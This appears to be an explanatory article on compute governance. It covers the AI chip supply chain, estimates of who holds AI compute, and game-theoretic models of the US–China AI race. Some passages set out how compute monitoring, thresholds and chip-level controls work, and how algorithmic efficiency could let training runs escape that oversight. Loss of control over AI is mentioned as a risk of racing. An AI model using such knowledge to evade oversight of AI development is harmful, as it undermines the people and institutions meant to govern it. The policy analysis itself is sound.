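# Compute governance and the AI arms race between the United States, China and smaller nations

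## What is AI compute, and why can governments control it?

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it comes from data centres that each hold thousands of specialised chips. Compute governance means using control over those chips and data centres to influence who develops and runs AI, and how. Governments already do this by funding national computing facilities, subsidising researchers' access to chips, restricting chip exports to rivals and setting rules for models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute.

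The United States and China are the main competitors for compute. They produce most of the world's leading AI systems, and American companies hold most of the AI chips. Other countries have to decide how much compute to buy, build or do without. This choice is hardest for middle-sized states, often called "middle powers", which are countries other than the United States and China with real economic or technical capacity.

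### From chip design to data centre

An AI chip, also known as an accelerator, is a processor built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The usual point of reference is the Nvidia H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000.

Production starts with a design. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all design AI chips, and by late 2025 they had shipped roughly 20 million, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips and over 66 percent of the computing capacity in use. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, and produces a set of files that describe the chip's physical layout.

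Most chip designers don't own a factory. They send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC builds the circuits on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon usually 300 millimetres across. It needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them.

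The processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with several memory chips stacked together and placed close to the processor. Its three suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Epoch AI judged it perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. TSMC then joins the memory and processor into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. Packaging used to be a low-technology final step, but it now determines bandwidth, power use and how many working units come out of a batch of costly parts, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out. Contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron put the finished chips into servers.

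Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 2025 market shares for these stages and used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to compare how concentrated they are. The index is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, so it reaches 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Stage | Leading suppliers | Share | Index |
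|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Three firms | 74% | 2,030 |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Plants in Taiwan | 92% | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 57% for the largest | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% | 1,410 |

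The companies in the last row are hyperscalers, which run the largest cloud data centres and rent out computing power. As of 2026, even OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The hyperscalers' stage is the least concentrated in the table, although public debate about concentration in AI tends to focus on these large American firms. The most concentrated stages come earlier in the supply chain, among suppliers that most users of AI never deal with. A stage like this, where one supplier or its government can hold up everyone else, is called a chokepoint.

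Data centres contain different mixtures of chips, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. They divide a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million. The unit is crude because it ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia's H800, for example, counts as a full H100-equivalent because it matches the H100 in peak operations, even though its memory and connections are weaker.

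### Training and inference

Training creates a model from data. Chips process vast amounts of text, images or other material, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions.

Training a model and running it, which is called inference, both need compute, but in very different patterns. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a single copy then runs on a cluster of only a few. A popular service runs many copies at once, so inference uses more of the world's AI compute than training does. Amazon's cloud division put inference at 90 percent of its machine-learning workload as early as 2021. Newer "reasoning" models add to the load because they give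 better answers when they run for longer.

A good deal of compute also goes into work that never reaches the public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only 9.6 percent paid for the final training of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificially generated training data and unreleased models. Final training accounted for 22.6 percent of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. A competitor that learns from the leaders which ideas work might skip many of the experiments, though three companies are too few to show how much this saves.

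Developers buy all this compute because more of it has reliably produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's prediction errors fall predictably as its compute, data and size grow. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Better chips explain only a small part of that growth. The performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Staying at the frontier mostly requires spending more, which is why so few companies and countries are there.

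Others can still use what frontier developers produce. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, which for the leading open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. They can also use distillation, which means training a smaller or weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### Four properties of compute

Building AI takes data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them. A government could try to influence AI through any of these. The standard argument for choosing compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), a report by nineteen people from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. The report rates each input on four properties. Compute was the only input that scored high on any of them, and it scored high on all four.

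Large AI computing clusters are hard to hide because they need so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips that Amazon announced in 2023 would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the largest sites now approach a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes. It is harder to tell what a data centre is used for, because most large ones do ordinary computing and look much the same from above as those used for AI.

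Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever has the chips can keep others from using them or cut off a user's access. While a chip is working for one user, it is not available to another. Information is harder to control, because once someone publishes a method, others can copy it at almost no cost and nobody can recall the copies. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

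Compute can also be measured, unlike the talent of a research team. Inspectors can count chips, and each type has a known speed, so a law can set a numerical threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models above 10^26, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, however, and regulators have so far relied on the figures developers report. No jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking those figures, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

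The last property is the concentrated supply chain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 plants that matter for AI chips, and they all depend on the same few suppliers of machines and memory. This is hard to change. ASML has a monopoly on EUV lithography machines, a technology that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. But the supply chain could become less concentrated. Huawei, which US export rules cut off from TSMC, has its chips made through a separate supply chain and accounted for about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025.

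Sastry and colleagues see three uses for government control of compute. The first is visibility, or knowing who is building and running advanced AI. A government could require cloud companies to report very large training runs, or join other governments in keeping an international register of chips. The second is allocation, or changing who gets compute. Governments do this through export controls and through public computing programmes for researchers, such as those in the United States and Britain. The third is enforcement. Manufacturers might limit the connections between chips so that buyers could not combine them into a cluster big enough for frontier training, or a large training run might need several parties' consent to start.

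These uses are at very different stages. Cloud companies already hold the billing records that reporting would need. Meters inside the chips, which an international treaty would rely on most, are the least ready. They have no working prototype, and Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which measures are desirable. They warned that careless controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and they recommended leaving small-scale computing alone.

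That exemption is also practical. The case for control is based on large clusters of data-centre chips. The authors expected phones and other devices to carry out a large amount of inference and did not think any single actor could control most of it. They also did not expect such devices to run the most powerful models.

### How better algorithms weaken control

The main limit on compute governance is that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. As developers find better model designs, training methods and data, later models match earlier ones with far less training.

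Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed for a given level of AI performance is falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an older estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that it halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7 times a year. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a halving time of two months, but this depends on how much weight its author chose to give each level of capability. MIRI favours restraints on AI development.

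The spread matters a great deal for policy because it affects how soon a model could be trained on few enough chips to escape most monitoring. Cutting a training run from 100,000 chips to 100, without making it longer, would take seven years if the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, three years at a factor of 10, and about 20 months at a factor of 60. Better chips would shorten all three timelines.

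The estimates differ so much partly because companies seldom disclose their training compute, and because models reach top scores on the standard tests before researchers can measure a long trend. It is also unclear whether one rate of progress applies to developers of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. One was the move from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In small experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, developers who already have a lot of compute save the most, and those with small clusters cannot count on the estimated rate. However, the experiments stopped at around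 10^18 operations, and the conclusion relies on extending the curves to 10^23. Better training data, which is easier to copy than a data centre, probably explains another large part of the gains.

As training becomes more efficient, the developers with the most chips use the savings to train still better models, so efficiency alone does not put those with fewer chips ahead. Smaller clusters can then match last year's abilities, while the frontier moves on. Control over chips therefore affects who gets an ability first more than who gets it eventually. A fixed legal compute threshold will gradually miss models as capable as those it once covered, and regulators who lower it will have to watch more and smaller clusters. Barnett, who works at MIRI and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, argues that governing AI through compute would probably no longer be feasible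 once a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

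## Who holds the world's AI compute?

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China control most of the infrastructure behind it, as GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) points out. Most recent estimates give the United States more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute and China between 5 and 10 percent.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A chip can be in one country, belong to a company from another and be used by a customer in a third. The government of the country where a data centre is located may also have less say over it than the government of the country where its operator or chip designer is based.

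### How much AI compute there is

Epoch AI estimates the world total from the sales of the five largest AI chip designers, which had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). Fewer were running, because a delivered chip can wait weeks or months for installation. If installation took three months, about 16 million were in operation, and if it took six months, about 12 million were. The sales figures are also uncertain. Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals for individual chips span roughly a factor of two, and its estimates for Amazon's chips are the weakest.

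The world's total AI compute tripled in 2025. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A newer figure from Epoch AI is lower, at 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but it measures growth in the compute added each quarter rather than in the total. It also leaves out 2023, when additions grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put the past year's growth in compute at 2.6-fold. If the total grows between 2.6-fold and threefold in 2026, it will reach 50 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

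At that pace, more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute is less than a year old. A country's share therefore depends mostly on what it has bought recently, and an estimate from early 2025 leaves out most of today's compute.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI keeps a dataset of 786 large clusters of AI chips built since 2010, of which 482 have a confirmed location and a known performance. *Compute Power by Geography*, a Visuals for Humans graphic based on this dataset, puts 77.6 percent of the listed capacity in the United States and 10.8 percent in China as of 2025.

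These shares describe only the clusters that researchers know about. The dataset covers an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance, according to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions. The gaps are probably worst for China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the data up to July 2025, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

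The other way is to trace chips through customs records. Almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so its trade records show where many of them went next. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a database built on these records, with an allowance for chips that China makes itself, and updated it in November. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries combined.

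The American share is also rising, and reached 78 percent of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the database. According to the same report, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, well above its share of computing power. The average AI chip in China would then be about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, partly because US export controls keep the most powerful chips out of the country.

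A list of data centres misses whatever their owners don't disclose, while customs records can miss chips that traders mislabel or send through other countries. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their similar estimates for the United States and China are reassuring. Neither method is much help for a single middle-sized state, whose share may be smaller than the error in the estimate.

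Another approach is to ask what kind of chips a country has at all. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, took a census of the places where the largest cloud companies rent out AI chips. They divided countries into three groups:

- "Compute North" countries host chips powerful enough to be useful for developing AI models.
- "Compute South" countries host only chips better suited to running finished models.
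- "Compute Desert" countries have no AI chips in the public cloud.

The division is based on the idea that a government can most easily regulate computing on its own territory. By this reasoning, a Compute North government could set conditions on how developers train models, a Compute South government could set conditions on how companies use them, and a Compute Desert government would have little to regulate directly. But a census of the public cloud leaves out clusters that companies and governments keep for their own use. It also assumes that the host country has control, which is often doubtful when the cloud company is foreign.

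### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, and almost 4 million of those came from its own TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

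Everyone else owned the remaining 24 percent or so, including smaller American cloud companies, SpaceXAI, and all the companies, universities and governments in the rest of the world. Middle-sized states and their companies must therefore own well under a quarter of the total, although nobody has published a good estimate of their share.

These figures don't measure where compute is located. American hyperscalers often build abroad, so some of the compute they own is in Europe, Asia or the Gulf. Epoch AI also assigns ownership informally, and outside investors partly own some of the data centres it credits to a technology company.

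China's share is about twice as high by location as by ownership, and smuggling probably explains much of the difference. The ownership figure leaves out chips that entered China in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI separately estimated that smugglers brought in 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Chinese companies' recorded holdings were just over 1 million. Adding the median would raise their share of world compute to 8 or 9 percent, and adding the highest figure would raise it to about 13 percent. Some of these chips may already be in the import data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

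Even the highest estimate leaves a wide gap between the United States and China. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is nearly twice the recorded holdings of Chinese companies at the end of 2025.

China's share under each of these measures excludes the compute that its companies rent abroad. US export rules generally permit such rentals, with some restrictions on the customer and the use, according to Epoch AI's smuggling research. If an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer, the chips count as Malaysian by location and American by ownership. Chinese developers therefore have more compute than China's share by either measure suggests, but it isn't clear how much more.

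Some American companies also use compute that other companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference, regardless of who owned it.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
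| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The medians total about 6.1 million, or a little under 40 percent of the compute in operation, assuming chips take three months to install. Much of the rest probably went to recommendation systems for advertising and social media, to smaller developers and to people running open-weight models. Google's cloud business, for instance, uses about half of the company's machine-learning compute.

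Much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading laboratories, but that may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of operating compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20 percent and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would reach about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. By the spring of 2026, the hourly price of renting AI chips had already risen by about 30 percent that year, probably because of demand from these two companies. Countries that plan to rent compute will therefore face prices that depend partly on the two companies' demand.

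### Whose law and technology data centres depend on

International law gives a government two main grounds for regulating a data centre. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens within its borders, and under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. A data centre in one country with an operator from another can therefore face demands from both governments. The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data on request, including data they store abroad.

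Throughout the AI supply chain, the location of an activity can differ from the nationality of the company behind it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and records which countries are connected to each. Swiss companies are linked to nine elements, but production and operations in Switzerland are linked to only one. Vietnam shows the reverse pattern, with four elements linked to its territory and one to its companies. Neither kind of link is enough to show that a government has control over an element.

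*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines how often foreign companies run the data centres that countries build at home. The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them, all outside the United States. The projects include supercomputers and cloud systems as well as ordinary data centres, and some were still being planned. For each one, the researchers recorded details such as its cost, purpose, suppliers and operator's nationality. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the facility or provided its cloud services, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

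Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the study uses investment as a stand-in for compute. Investment in the projects totaled $360 billion.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
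| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these accounted for almost half of the investment because they tended to be the largest. Chinese companies had a much smaller share, at 5 percent. Most of that was in China, and their projects in other countries made up only about 1 percent of the total. Chinese operators were most visible in parts of Africa and South Asia, while American operators were common in Europe, the Americas and some of the Middle East. Only five countries had both American and Chinese operators.

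American companies operated, owned, funded or supplied hardware for projects worth 93 percent of the AI investment. Every AI project whose chips could be identified used American designs. That includes projects run by domestic companies, so a country that keeps out foreign operators may still need the US government's permission to buy chips.

The exact shares are unreliable because the unidentified group is so large. If American companies ran all of it, their share of investment would be 84 percent instead of 48, and if domestic companies ran all of it, theirs would be 47 percent instead of 11. The researchers also stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction. Their method may have biased the sample as well. They began by asking the AI search tool Perplexity the same question about each country's "sovereign compute" projects and partnerships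 with large companies, which is likely to turn up projects with a big foreign partner more easily than less publicized domestic ones.

Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's compute the US government could reach, either because it was on US territory or because an American company operated it. They started with an estimate from Synergy Research Group, a market research company, that 54 percent of capacity was inside the United States. Measured by investment, American companies operated 48 percent of data centres elsewhere, so they added 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent to get 76 percent. For AI data centres, where the American share of investment outside the United States was 56 percent, the result was 80 percent.

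The starting figure is probably too low for AI. Synergy's 54 percent covers hyperscale data centres in general, many of which do ordinary computing, while Epoch AI's trade data puts 72 percent of AI compute in the United States. American companies are unlikely to operate much of the compute in China, so applying the 56 percent only to the 18 percent of AI compute outside both countries brings the total to about 82 percent. This is still a rough figure, because it relies on the same sample and on the assumption that a dollar of investment buys the same amount of compute everywhere.

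A legal claim also does not guarantee control. The US government could order an American company to hand over data or stop serving a customer abroad, but the host government could forbid the company to comply. The outcome depends on which government can enforce its demands, how far the company cooperates and what the two governments have agreed. A close ally with a large market has more bargaining power than a small state that relies on one American provider.

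Sovereign compute is compute that a government can rely on and direct under its own law. Hosting a data centre locally provides only part of this, because it lets the government inspect the site and apply its own rules there. A domestic operator would remove one foreign government's claim, but it might cost more or perform worse than an established American provider. Some governments may reasonably prefer a large data centre with a foreign operator to a smaller one that they control. Richardson and colleagues suggest that others may do better to spend the money on AI applications or training workers.

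About 12 percent of the local projects in the study had reported delays, cancellations, trouble finding customers or other serious setbacks. The rate was 30 percent in Malaysia and 25 percent in France and the Netherlands. The usual causes were political or regulatory problems and shortages of money, energy, skilled workers or chips. These rates may understate the difficulty of building in countries with weak power grids, because fewer companies try to build there.

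A country that relies on foreign chips has to keep buying them to maintain its share of world compute. World compute is growing 2.6-fold a year, so a country that could buy no new chips for a year would see its share fall by about 60 percent, even if all its existing chips kept working. Export controls that block only new purchases can therefore still weaken a country's position.

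## Is the competition between the United States and China an arms race?

In an arms race, two or more states build up their military power mainly because each fears the other's build-up. An arms race has no set end point. The term describes the states' motives as well as their speed, so two countries could both buy enormous numbers of chips for commercial reasons without being in an arms race.

Scholars of international relations explain many arms races with the security dilemma. One state arms to protect itself. Its rival cannot tell whether the new weapons are for defence or attack, so it arms too, and both end up poorer and no safer. The dilemma is worst when weapons for attack and defence look alike and when attackers have the advantage.

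AI compute is especially hard to classify as civilian or military, because a cluster that serves advertisements could also train a model for cyberattacks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. As a result, two governments can look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead.

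### When restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a game between two countries. AGI here means AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Both countries want it, and exactly one will reach it first. They choose at the same time whether to develop AI at a baseline pace or to race by moving resources away from reducing risks. If either races, both face greater danger from the technology, which could include misuse, war or loss of control over the AI.

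Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2, since the second country can still adopt the technology. If both countries race or both are cautious, each has an even chance of coming first and an expected payoff of 6, before subtracting any shared loss from racing. If only one races, it has a 75 percent chance of coming first, so its expected payoff is 8 before the loss, and the cautious country's is 4. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the shared loss is 1 and when it is 3.

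| This country | Its rival | Payoff if racing costs 1 | Payoff if racing costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 6 | 6 |
| Races | Holds back | 7 | 5 |
| Holds back | Races | 3 | 1 |
| Races | Races | 5 | 3 |

If racing costs a country 1, it does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both countries therefore race and get 5, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to hold back would be hard to keep because each country would gain by breaking it.

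At a cost of 3, a country that races against a cautious rival gets 5 instead of the 6 it would get by holding back, so mutual restraint is now stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country that held back alone would get 1 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a coordination game or stag hunt, and the outcome depends on whether each side trusts the other to hold back. With these numbers, the game changes from one type to the other at a cost of 2.

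Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards. If they don't, the less worried government decides the outcome. A government that rates the risk at 1 will race whatever its rival does. A rival that rates the risk at 3 will then race too, because racing gives it a payoff of 3 instead of 1.

In a longer version of the game, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives and earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose again that racing costs 1. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as a country earns at least about 0.11 more per round by holding back than by racing alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn at least 1 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when governments believe AGI is close. It is harder still if the faster developer attracts more customers, which seems likely in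 a commercial market.

Even a quite low probability of catastrophe may be enough to make restraint stable. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, considers a race to build superintelligence, or AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If its rival does not build superintelligence, a country does better not to build it either once the probability of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe. The threshold is 10 percent if the harm is 9 times the value of winning, and 1 percent if it is 99 times that value.

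This formula does not include the harm from losing the race, which is the usual reason people give for racing. That harm makes it riskier to hold back alone, so each side needs better evidence that the other is holding back too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the situation a "trust dilemma" for similar reasons. They argue that if superintelligence would be powerful enough to justify a race, the race would also bring a high risk of war and loss of control.

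### How competitors give up safety

Developers can also choose how much to cut safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

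A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues calculated the safety levels at which no team would gain by changing its choice. The table applies their formulas with a maximum capability of 1.

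| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, lower enmity always reduces the risk, and extra teams usually increase it. Extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. The winner is then likely to be a strong team that sees little need to take risks, and having more teams makes this more likely.

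In the model, information surprisingly makes the race more dangerous. Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, take the fewest risks. If they know every team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a rival close behind therefore gives up almost all its precautions.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to make AI safe. In the model, a longer lead makes the winner more careful. But policies that lengthen the lead, such as chip export restrictions, may also increase enmity, and if the lead and the enmity both double, the leader is no safer. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to attack first and the United States to use its lead to make AI safe. They see little sign that the Trump administration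 would do so.

The model leaves out a lot, including how much each team invests, and makes every team equally hostile to every other. But it describes teams rather than countries, which suits AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another as well as with Chinese companies. An agreement between the two governments would leave that competitive pressure in place unless it also limited what the companies could do.

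### Does the evidence fit the label?

American officials often talk as if they were in an arms race. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" on its cover. According to The Wire China, a news magazine, fear that China would develop AGI first was also one motive for the Biden administration's chip export controls.

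Both governments have also acted to reduce their dependence on each other or to keep the other behind. In late 2025, China began requiring its chipmakers to use at least 50 percent domestic equipment when they add capacity. In May 2026, American lawmakers proposed a bill that would make allies follow US export controls. Späth (2026) gives both examples in *The Great AI Game*, an analysis by the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry.

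Armed forces already have practical reasons to want AI. In February 2026, American planners used the Maven Smart System, which includes Anthropic's Claude, to help select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. In tests, a team of 20 people using Maven matched the speed and efficiency of a 2,000-person targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war.

This takes little compute. Späth reports that on its busiest day in the Iran campaign, the system processed about 20 billion tokens, or fragments of text, roughly as many as 80,000 heavy civilian users would use in a day. Commercial chatbots have hundreds of millions of users. AI on drones needs even less data-centre compute because it can run on small onboard chips. Current military operations therefore cannot explain why the United States and China are building so much compute.

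The military case for very large clusters depends mostly on what AI might do later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that superintelligence could speed up all military research, and that a state with more chips could run more AI agents. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang was then head of the AI data company Scale AI.) The paper suggests that AI might locate hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence good enough to stop a nuclear counterattack. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because he expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But a government may fear such a breakthrough even if it isn't sure one is possible.

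Most of the build-up is private, which weakens the comparison with an arms race. Companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, according to Späth, and China's four largest internet companies have committed $84 billion to AI infrastructure by 2027. Private ownership does not rule out an arms race, since private companies also build weapons. But weapons makers mainly fill government orders, while most AI data centres serve businesses and consumers.

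Evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence is also thin. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of it in China's public statements or behaviour, and they see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, argues that China's strategy prioritises long-term development while American companies pursue superintelligence. Elsewhere, he calls the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A secret Chinese programme would undermine this conclusion, but nobody has produced good evidence of one.

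American technology companies stand to gain from the idea that the United States is in an AI race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how they have promoted it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. They have used it to argue for more energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and an end to state regulation of AI. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews the related idea of a cold war over AI and finds that it comes largely from officials and commentators who treat AI as a security matter. The threat may still be real, but the origins of these ideas are a reason to check claims about China against what China does.

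The US government has been inconsistent about restricting chip exports to China. It let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips there in 2025 and later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. If it believed it was in an all-out arms race, it would probably not let its rival buy the most important input.

Some critics reject the word "race" because AI competition has no finish line. An article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, makes this point and adds that AI knowledge leaks and rivals quickly copy it. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also sees no clear end point. This is a good objection to talk of "winning", but arms races have no finish line either, so it doesn't settle whether the competition is an arms race.

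Official American language and some trade policies on both sides fit the definition of an arms race, but most of the growth in compute does not. The competition looks more like a commercial contest with an added security rivalry. That could change if Chinese leaders come to believe that the United States is racing for superintelligence. In the stag hunt, a country that expects its rival to race does best to race as well, so calling the competition an arms race could help turn it into one.

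### Deterrence through sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states could prevent a race to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. A state that built superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system and endanger everyone if it didn't. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which a nuclear attack would provoke devastating retaliation.

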